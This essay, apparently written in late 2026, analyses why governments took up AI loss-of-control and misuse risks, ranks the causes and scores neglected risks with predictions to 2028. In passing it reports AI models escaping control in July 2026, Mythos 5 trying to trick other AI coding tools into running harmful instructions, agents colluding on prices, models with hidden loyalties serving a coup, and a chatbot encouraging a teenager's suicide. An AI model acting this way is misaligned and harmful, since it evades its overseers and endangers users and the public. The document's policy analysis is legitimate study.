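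One of the community's proposals, "frontier AI regulation", suited a government that disliked regulation. Its advocates observed that the most capable models needed enormous and fast-growing amounts of computing power. A government could therefore set a computing threshold, regulate the few companies above it and leave everyone else alone. Both Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act use such thresholds. Other proposals came from established politicians. On 13 June 2023 the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and his old opponent, the former Conservative leader William Hague, published *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), which called for a national laboratory to work with companies and other countries on safe AI. Five days later the government named safety research as a key focus of its taskforce.

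Money alone did not produce the shift, since the community's political influence rose in the year after it lost one of its largest donors. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had given heavily to the same causes through the FTX Future Fund. His company went bankrupt that November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the fund dissolved.

The community's stricter proposals also failed, as governments chose the ones that required the least of them. In April 2023 a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, sketched a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, but Congress did not pass it. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, *Taking control* (2023) defined an "adequate" summit as one that would acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the scaling of AI. It called voluntary measures that ignored extinction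 "insufficient", and by that standard the Bletchley Declaration was insufficient.

The AI ethics community also had people and proposals, and it too influenced the rules on its subject. Campos and Schiff credit it with unusual success in getting its concerns into government documents, and both the AI Act and the executive order address bias. Labor economists had studied automation for decades, but accounts of 2023 mention no comparable network that offered ministers a ready-made institution to deal with job loss and the people to run it.

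### Departments that already handled threats

Governments already have officials who deal with weapons, hackers and hostile states. If a minister describes AI as a new way to make a virus, the officials who work on viruses can take it on without a new law or a large budget. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, parts of the US Department of Homeland Security that deal with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks became involved because of growing concern about AI and national security. In Britain, the head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce.

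Events after 2025 support this explanation more strongly than those of 2023. Under Trump, the American testing center kept misuse among its stated priorities but dropped loss of control. Both risks had the same advocates and testing center, so the difference probably comes from how well each fitted existing security work.

But security officials had been interested in AI for years without doing much about either risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 American texts and statements from government, technical organizations and the press, tagging passages with thirty codes and counting how often each appeared. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, "militarization" accounted for 10.7 percent of the tags and "regulation" for 3.3 percent. In Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.6 and 20.3 percent. The commission's report also referred to China 696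 times. These counts partly reflect each document's purpose, since a national security commission will write more about armies than a president's general order on AI. But they do suggest that when security institutions first took up AI, they saw it mainly as a competition to win.

Loss of control is harder to explain by departmental responsibility. No department was responsible for it in 2023, but it was still included at Bletchley and in the British institute's work. The EU covered both risks through a product safety law. Most governments have an employment ministry, but job loss still did not get onto the summit's agenda. Having a responsible department may help a risk stay on the agenda more than it helps the risk get there.

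### Something to measure

Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, gave governments practical work to assign their staff in response to a new risk. They gave the British taskforce a purpose, and companies could promise to run them and legislators could require them. Testing was also available when Sunak wanted to act without legislating. The taskforce could start work with ARC Evals in 2023 because ARC Evals had already tested models for the ability to copy themselves.

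It is hard to imagine an equivalent for job loss. An examiner can check whether a model does a bookkeeper's tasks, but whether bookkeepers lose their jobs depends on employers, customers, wages and interest rates. Disinformation partly has the same problem, since a false story does harm only if people read and believe it. But researchers can test in an experiment how well a model persuades or manipulates someone. Britain's institute has tested this, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), and the EU's Code covers manipulation too. Institutions built for other risks thus took up the testable part of the disinformation problem, which is fairly good evidence for this explanation.

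Tests make it easier to act on a risk that politicians have already chosen, but there are two difficulties with treating them as the reason for the choice. First, much of the testing came after the political attention, because governments paid for institutes that then developed better tests. In 2023 the tests were crude, and ministers may have chosen the risks before the tests. Second, researchers had been testing AI systems for bias for years, yet ministers left bias out of the summit's focus and later excluded it from the British institute's work.

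Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They compare such demands with arguments that delayed action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They recommend that governments first adopt rules that produce evidence, such as those that help people identify and study risks. If they are right, using tests to decide which risks deserve action may leave a serious risk without coverage because nobody has found an easy way to measure it.

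### What the companies wanted

The most cynical explanation is that AI companies steered governments' attention toward distant dangers and away from problems that would cost them money now, such as copyright, bias and privacy. Large companies can also benefit from strict rules if smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to license companies that develop advanced AI.

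In Politico, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies", and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, saw "an agenda to control the development of large language models". Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously, but likewise argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

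Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* (2024) explains the shift without assuming a conspiracy. She compared the G7's Hiroshima process, OECD reports and the British summit with Responsible Innovation, an approach that asks what a technology is for and gives the public a real say in shaping it. She found that a few developed countries dominated, that officials mostly discussed risk management, and that the public had a rather passive role. She calls this a "governance fix", by analogy with the belief that engineers can solve social problems quickly. In a later summary of the article, she adds that favoring technical solutions lets technology companies promote their own interests. If officials define a problem as technical, the companies' own engineers become the obvious people to consult. Her comparison shows convincingly what these initiatives lacked, but haste could also explain the gaps, since the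 British organized their summit in about five months.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at frontier models would impose costs on the companies that critics said would benefit, and would give smaller developers an advantage. He also denied that money motivated the funder or its grantees, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon said that it did not choose fellows for their views on long-term risk and had no particular policy goals. Other experts doubted that licensing would hit the richest companies hardest. Their doubt is reasonable, because those companies can afford the lawyers.

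Later events favor Levine on the design of the rules. California's SB 53 places most of its duties on the largest developers, and no federal licensing system followed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, though it addressed the risks they had supposedly promoted for their own benefit. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Companies had more success in keeping the rules mild. They negotiated the terms on which governments could test their models, set their own thresholds and, in California, ended up with a disclosure law instead of one that could block a release.

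Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared that Open Philanthropy was protecting AI companies, but politicians friendly to the industry accused it of turning the public against AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that it had paid for a global campaign of alarm about AI. His evidence, according to Fortune (2025), was a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the United States differ in too many ways for the poll to establish what caused that gap. Open Philanthropy may have done some of what each side alleged, but neither charge explains well why governments favored loss of control and catastrophic misuse over all other risks.

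The theory that company interest drove the shift is also hard to test using job loss. Companies that sell automation presumably prefer not to discuss unemployment, so the topic's absence from the summit fits the theory. But if ministers had put job loss on the agenda, a critic could have said that companies wanted to advertise how powerful their products were.

### Did advocates ask for laws too early?

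Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that advocates had asked too much of the policy window that opened with ChatGPT. Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, accepted that the risks were real but objected to the timing. He argued that laws against capabilities that did not yet exist imposed immediate burdens for benefits that nobody could see. To win support, advocates had to describe alarming scenarios, and they would lose credibility if those did not happen when predicted. He thought this had already happened with biological weapons, where some decision-makers had come to see the danger as more urgent than the evidence supported.

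Pushing for laws early also created opposition. The campaign for SB 1047 had united open-source developers, academics and smaller companies against it, and they could regroup quickly to fight the next bill. In Europe, safety advocates had defended the whole AI Act to save the part they cared about, and had come to share its unpopularity. Safety institutes, by contrast, had built expertise while provoking little political opposition. Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on funding and protecting them, so that respected government bodies could make recommendations when the risks became concrete and the next chance to legislate came. He conceded that his argument was weaker if dangerous AI might arrive suddenly, without smaller incidents first.

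Within three months, the first part of Leicht's forecast looked very accurate. Trump revoked the executive order that Leicht had described as in peril, and in Paris the American and French governments pushed safety aside. Shamir and Khullar (2025) complained in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the leaders of the G7, which had started the Hiroshima process, mostly left advanced AI models out of their discussions that June. Opinio Juris describes a similar turn in British policy, which Leicht had called an exception.

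Leicht's view of legislation has held up less well. California passed SB 53 a year after SB 1047 failed, and New York followed. SB 1047 may have organized the opposition, but it also started the process that produced the milder SB 53. The EU's duties took effect on schedule, and most leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter of its Code. Leicht doubted that the EU's influence would reach far as its role in AI declined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) traces the regulatory concept of "general-purpose AI" to the AI Act and uses it to compare countries outside the frontier. The Act has evidently influenced how people discuss the subject, but this does not show that other countries have copied its duties.

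The early warnings about biological weapons also seem less premature now than they did in December 2024. Less than six months later, Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for helping amateurs make such weapons, and OpenAI made a similar judgment that summer. These judgments don't prove that the warnings were right.

The escapes of July 2026 are the strongest evidence against waiting to push for legislation. They were the kind of limited, concrete incident that Leicht expected to create a better opportunity. The Commission could demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks because the EU had passed the AI Act two years earlier, more than three years after it was proposed. If European advocates had waited for the first escape, legislators might now be debating a first draft.

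Leicht was right about the value of institutes, but too confident that they could stay out of politics. Britain's institute has lasted and produced some of the best evidence on loss of control. The American center also survived, but it lost directors, stopped publishing and still has no law establishing it. This supports his advice to establish such bodies by law, which would itself have required an early legislative campaign. Chatham House (2026) also recommends giving institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, under conditions agreed beforehand. An institute with only an advisory role can tell a government that a model has escaped, but must rely on others to act.

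### How the causes rank

The jump in AI capability was the most important cause. Most of the others existed in some form before November 2022 and had led to little more than a few sentences in official strategies. But the jump was just as relevant to job loss and disinformation, so something else must have favored loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

The funded research community was probably the most important source of that help, because it supplied trained people as well as ideas, and no similar community existed for job loss. The warnings rank third. They made the subject respectable, and the company heads took it directly to the prime minister, but warnings from equally eminent people had failed before. The availability of tests ranks fourth. It best explains why governments responded by setting up institutes, and why manipulation was later added to the risks they examined.

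The fit between these risks and the work of security departments ranks fifth among the causes of the 2023 shift, though it would rank much higher in explaining what survived in the United States after 2025. Company interest ranks last. It strongly affected how strict the rules were, but probably had less effect on which risks they addressed.

The top-ranked cause is fairly certain, but the order of the others is much less certain because the causes were connected. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety before the center organized the extinction statement, members of the research community helped develop the tests, and some of the people who gave the warnings ran the companies. Someone who counted the statement as a product of the funded community, rather than as a warning, would rank that community higher and the warnings lower, even if they agreed about what happened.

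Several other rankings would fit the facts about as well, because the six causes overlap and there is essentially only one episode to study. Records of how British officials chose the summit's two risks would help rank the causes, particularly if they showed that ministers had seriously considered job loss and why they dropped it. A study of countries that experienced the ChatGPT shock without a well-funded safety community would also help. If some of them built similar institutions without copying Britain or the United States, the safety community should rank lower.

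## What the case predicts for risks still neglected

The same kinds of causes should also affect which AI risks governments take up next. No institution is yet responsible for several risks that worry experts, such as harm from interacting AI agents or a small group using AI to seize a country. Predictions with specific dates about these risks are a better test of the explanation than another look at 2023, because we already know what happened then.

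### Six conditions for gaining coverage

Most of the causes translate into conditions that a risk can meet:

1. Legislators can hold a particular actor responsible.
2. Testers have a usable way to check for the danger.
3. A government department already does similar work.
4. Somebody has written proposals that a government could adopt.
5. The companies affected would accept some kind of rule.
6. An event has drawn public attention to the risk.

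A risk gets 2 points for each condition it clearly meets, 1 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it doesn't meet, so the maximum score is 12. The table shows scores for catastrophic misuse and loss of control as they stood in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release.

| Condition | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible actor | 2: the user, and a few developers | 2: a few developers |
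| Usable test | 1: early attempts to provoke harmful answers | 1: first experiments on self-copying |
| Similar department | 2: weapons, police and cybersecurity agencies | 0: none |
| Ready proposals | 1: rules for weapons, few for models | 1: research agendas, few draft rules |
| Willing companies | 1: some banned harmful uses | 1: some had safety teams |
| Event | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 |

ChatGPT's release added two points to each total. By the Bletchley summit a year later, advocates had proposals ready and the leading companies had agreed to some testing, which raised the totals to 11 for catastrophic misuse and 9 for loss of control.

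The scores fit the history because the conditions were drawn from that history. In October 2022, they would have given little reason to expect loss of control to become a covered risk. Job loss would have scored only slightly lower, at 3 or 4, since employment ministries existed and statisticians could count jobs. Bias would have scored about 10, which matches its better coverage in those years. The equal weights are only a convenience, so a one-point gap between two risks means very little.

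A more recent case fits the pattern, though it again concerns misuse. After reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed, the Trump administration issued an executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models. TechTarget, a trade publication, likewise argues that security threats get attention first because officials can easily assign them to someone, but most of its interviewees work for companies that sell AI or security products.

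### How severe experts think the risks are

A high total means that a risk is convenient to govern, not that it is severe. The best available evidence on severity is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

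For each risk, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

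The average expert gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken, and power centralization 18 percent. The uncertainty ranges, 15 to 28 percent and 12 to 25 percent, overlap too much to show which risk is greater. AI pursuing its own goals was given about 17 percent. The table shows the chances that remained with pragmatic measures, and how many of 684 US federal documents set out real measures against each risk.

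| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 48 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 2 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 7 |
| Power centralization | 11% | 1 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 9% | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 7% | 41 |

Federal documents' coverage of a risk follows its severity very loosely. Experts thought power centralization about as dangerous as weapons and cyberattacks, but only one federal document covers it, compared with 48 for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts' concern does not depend on specialists overrating their own subject. When Saeri and colleagues asked all participants to choose up to three top concerns from the full list, 23.5 percent chose power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

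The percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. The definition of catastrophe is also much easier to meet through financial losses than through deaths. US transport officials value a life at roughly $13 million, so a million deaths would equal $13 trillion, or 130 times the $100 billion threshold. A wave of layoffs could therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died, which may have raised the figure for inequality and unemployment in particular.

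The survey is less useful for the first condition on the checklist, a responsible actor. Experts considered general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies highly responsible for nearly all 24 risks, including those that governments already cover. But legislators need a harm that a court or regulator can trace to somebody, not just a general view about who ought to act.

### Five neglected risks

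The table scores five risks as of December 2026. The row on power covers only AI-enabled coups, because competition law already deals with ordinary market power.

| Risk | Actor | Test | Department | Proposals | Companies | Event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Concentration of power (AI-enabled coups) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Loss of the economic value of human work | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
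| AI welfare | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the dangers of interacting AI agents into failures to coordinate, conflict and collusion. Suppose two retailers let AI agents set their prices, and the agents learn that both retailers earn more if neither undercuts the other. Customers overpay, although neither retailer asked for this and each can show that its own agent followed instructions. Competition authorities have long dealt with collusion between people, so part of handling such cases would be familiar to them.

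*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends testing for such failures with simulations, staged tests that gradually increase the possible damage, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. These methods suit an organization that governs all the agents involved, but no single organization governs them all when they belong to competing companies.

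One Delphi participant suggested that providers that carry messages between agents could ensure sensitive requests are authenticated. Legislators could adopt this idea fairly easily, and companies have reason to accept it, because customers won't let an agent spend their money if it can't tell whom it is dealing with. Another participant thought that interacting agents mostly make other risks worse and that controls on individual systems would help. If so, rules for single models already address part of the problem.

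No event has yet made the public think about multi-agent risks. The closest may be Mythos 5's attempt to trick other people's AI coding tools into running harmful instructions, but that was a small part of an incident about one model.

Researchers have clearly described the risk of AI-enabled coups and proposed some remedies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. AI systems doing their jobs might obey. A head of government could deploy systems loyal to him personally, or someone senior at an AI company could secretly train models to serve him. The proposed remedies include auditing models for hidden loyalties and preventing any one person from controlling the most capable systems.

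Auditors can use existing methods for finding backdoors to look for hidden loyalties, though these methods might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Companies would presumably welcome protection from a disloyal employee more than limits on their own executives. The hardest problem is that no suitable department exists. Security services protect the state against plotters, but they report to the government, which may itself be plotting.

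Governments already have employment ministries and publish job figures every month, but they have no one to hold responsible for the devaluation of human work. Each employer that replaces its staff with software acts lawfully, and the fall in the value of work shows up only in the total. New York has tried to measure the problem since March 2025 by asking employers whether automation contributed to the mass layoffs they report. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large employers report AI-related job cuts to the Labor Department. Replacing the lost income would require a far larger program. One Delphi participant thought that stopping the devaluation would take such a radical change of values that it was impossible.

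AI welfare is the possibility that some AI systems could suffer or have other interests that people ought to respect. Responsibility would clearly fall on developers, who decide how to train and use their models, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a system can suffer. Anthropic has employed a researcher on the subject since 2024 and has let some Claude models end abusive conversations. Governments have mostly ignored the idea or ruled it out. Utah, for example, passed a law in 2024 barring public bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person.

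The Delphi study does not establish how serious the risk to AI welfare is, because its scale did not include harm to AI systems and participants disagreed about what they were rating. One participant thought there was a more than 99.999 percent chance that the risk amounts to nothing, but added that if developers did create systems that could suffer, they might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Another expected the harm to come mainly from people who wrongly believe that AI systems have feelings and make bad decisions as a result.

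Gradual disempowerment falls short on nearly every condition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose their leverage, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Saeri and colleagues use the same argument to explain why some risks remain high after pragmatic measures.

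Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, which a statistics office could at least attempt. But no company causes the decline in influence by itself, and there is no obvious point at which to sound an alarm. Mengesha describes experiments modeled on climate policy in which players can avoid a disaster only if they jointly contribute enough. When they don't know where the threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. Researchers have not even agreed that gradual disempowerment has a threshold.

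### Predictions for the end of 2028

The predictions in the table apply to the EU, Britain, the US federal government and the US states, and run to 31 December 2028.

| Risk | Coverage in December 2026 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | Named | At least one of these governments will require companies to identify or authenticate AI agents that deal with other companies' systems |
| AI-enabled coups | Named at most | None will require developers to check their models for hidden loyalties |
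| Loss of the economic value of human work | Assigned to employment ministries as a general problem; named as an AI risk | A US federal, EU or British law will require large employers to report AI-related job cuts, but none will make AI developers pay for lost wages |
| AI welfare | Not named in any of the 684 federal documents | None will require developers to assess whether their models can suffer |
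| Gradual disempowerment | Not named as a distinct risk, though 64 federal documents mention loss of human agency | None will give an official body the job of measuring it |

Three of these predictions are that nothing will happen, which is easy to get right because most risks stay neglected for years. The predictions will support the checklist only if governments impose duties where it gives a reason to expect them, above all for multi-agent risks. If governments instead require checks for hidden loyalties or AI suffering but do not regulate interacting agents, the checklist is wrong about something important.

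Two years is a short but feasible time to pass a new law. Hung and colleagues found that several federal AI measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. At that pace, a bill introduced in early January 2027 would become law in late October 2028.

A shock could prove any of the negative predictions wrong. Mengesha reports that many researchers expect governments to accept costly measures only after a harmful incident or a near miss. A failed coup in which machines carried out orders that soldiers had refused would probably lead to a law on hidden loyalties within months, even if the risk had scored low until then.

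### Victims, lawsuits and press coverage

Some AI harms have become subject to rules with much less help from the research community that did the early work behind frontier AI policy. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Adam's father told a Senate hearing the next month that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from seeking his parents' help and offered to write his suicide note.

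California passed a law on companion chatbots a month after the hearing. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Newsom signed the law on the same day he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children. He had likewise vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the milder SB 53.

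In early 2024, companion chatbots would have scored well on two conditions, since each service had an identifiable operator and governments had agencies for consumer and child protection. They would have scored poorly on ready proposals and willing companies, but the lawsuits made up for these weaknesses. Unlike legislators, who can ignore a think tank's report, a judge has to respond to a complaint, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the Florida case to proceed. A lawsuit can also reveal chat logs and internal documents, and it gives reporters a family to interview. One Delphi participant quoted a news story about the Raines to justify a severity rating for competition between AI developers.

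Nudification apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In 2023 more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys they knew were sharing such pictures of them. In January 2026 xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused an international outcry by undressing women and children in photographs at users' request. EU legislators added a ban on these apps to the AI Act that July. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, and it also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

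The ban brings nudification apps to the fourth level of coverage, "subject to a duty". The ban was easy to write because an app with one harmful purpose fits a law that regulates uses of AI. Few politicians would want to defend such an app, and nobody needed an evaluation to show that the pictures were harmful.

The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Biased hiring software may harm more people than nudification apps, but rejected applicants rarely learn that software was the reason, and they have no image to show a reporter.

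### Which neglected risks could follow that route

For this route to work, someone has to know they were harmed and be able to identify a company that caused the harm. It also helps if the law already treats the harm as a wrong. Multi-agent risks could meet these conditions. If two companies' agents emptied a pensioner's savings account through a misunderstanding, the pensioner would notice, and a court would have to decide which company should pay. Such a case might lead to rules sooner than any research agenda would.

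Some people whose work loses value could also sue, but only over legally recognized wrongs. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement compensated them for the copying, but a translator who gets slightly less work every year because customers use a chatbot has nobody to sue for that loss.

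Like animals, AI systems cannot bring lawsuits, but many countries protect animals because people sympathize with them. Users who grow attached to a chatbot might campaign to protect it. Governments could then protect the most charming systems, which may not be the ones most able to suffer, if any AI system can suffer.

Lawsuits by victims offer little protection against AI-enabled coups, because a successful plotter would probably control the courts by the time anyone could sue. Rivals can bring competition cases against a dominant AI company earlier, but those cases concern prices and market access, not the loyalty of the company's models.

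Gradual disempowerment is the risk least suited to this route. Everyone would lose influence a little at a time, and no voter could show how much they had lost or to which company. When each person has only a small stake in a problem, people seldom organize against companies with a large one.

### Does covering one risk crowd out others?

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim of Bletchley's critics that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. They published their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

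Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, they worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about catastrophe leaves less for other harms.

But the experiments measured public opinion just after people had read a few headlines. Officials and parliamentary time are limited, so catastrophic risks could displace other work inside government even if voters cared about everything at once. Budget records and official remits provide mixed evidence on whether this has happened.

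The clearest transfer of money was in Britain, where the frontier taskforce took over the £100 million first meant for infrastructure and public service pilots. This mostly displaced a plan for economic growth rather than work on bias. Ministers excluded bias from the British institute's remit in 2025, but they did so during a political turn against "AI safety" in general, so the decision is weak evidence that staff were needed for work on weapons and loss of control.

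The American record fits the crowding-out theory even less well. When President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order, he ended its provisions on bias as well as those on weapons. The Paris summit likewise spent little time on either catastrophic risks or present harms. In these cases the different risks gained and lost political support together. This suggests that their advocates have more to fear from a government losing interest in AI risk than from one another.

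There are better signs of competition among the people who do the work. TechTarget reports that security teams in many organizations are taking over AI governance, while broader work on fairness and accountability often has no clear owner or has lost priority. The EU's small AI Office may face a similar choice, since each official it assigns to the July 2026 escapes cannot work on harmful manipulation. More funding would ease that problem, but giving the same team a new risk to cover would make it worse.

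### Leaving some risks to general law

Not every risk needs its own AI rule, since general law may already deal with it. One Delphi participant compared a general-purpose model to a knife, arguing that if the law held manufacturers responsible for knife crime, they would make blunt knives and criminals would switch to clubs.

This view is probably most persuasive for job loss. A worker who loses her job to software needs the same help as one who loses it to imports or a factory closure, and a law that helped only workers displaced by AI would leave officials arguing about what caused each layoff. Market concentration is similar, since competition authorities can block an AI merger under the same laws they use for supermarkets. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, also suggests that guardrails on models may not solve these problems, and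 that governments may need competition policy and labor protections as well.

This defense of general law assumes that the law is adequate and that someone applies it to AI. Unemployment insurance typically supports people for a few months while they look for similar work, which helps little if similar work no longer exists. Competition authorities can break up a company that charges too much, but may have no power over one that sells cheaply and gains political influence.

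General law is weakest against AI-enabled coups. Treason already carries severe penalties, but the law restrains people in power only if enough police officers, soldiers and judges are willing and able to enforce it. A government that had replaced many of them with obedient AI systems would have much less to fear from the rest.
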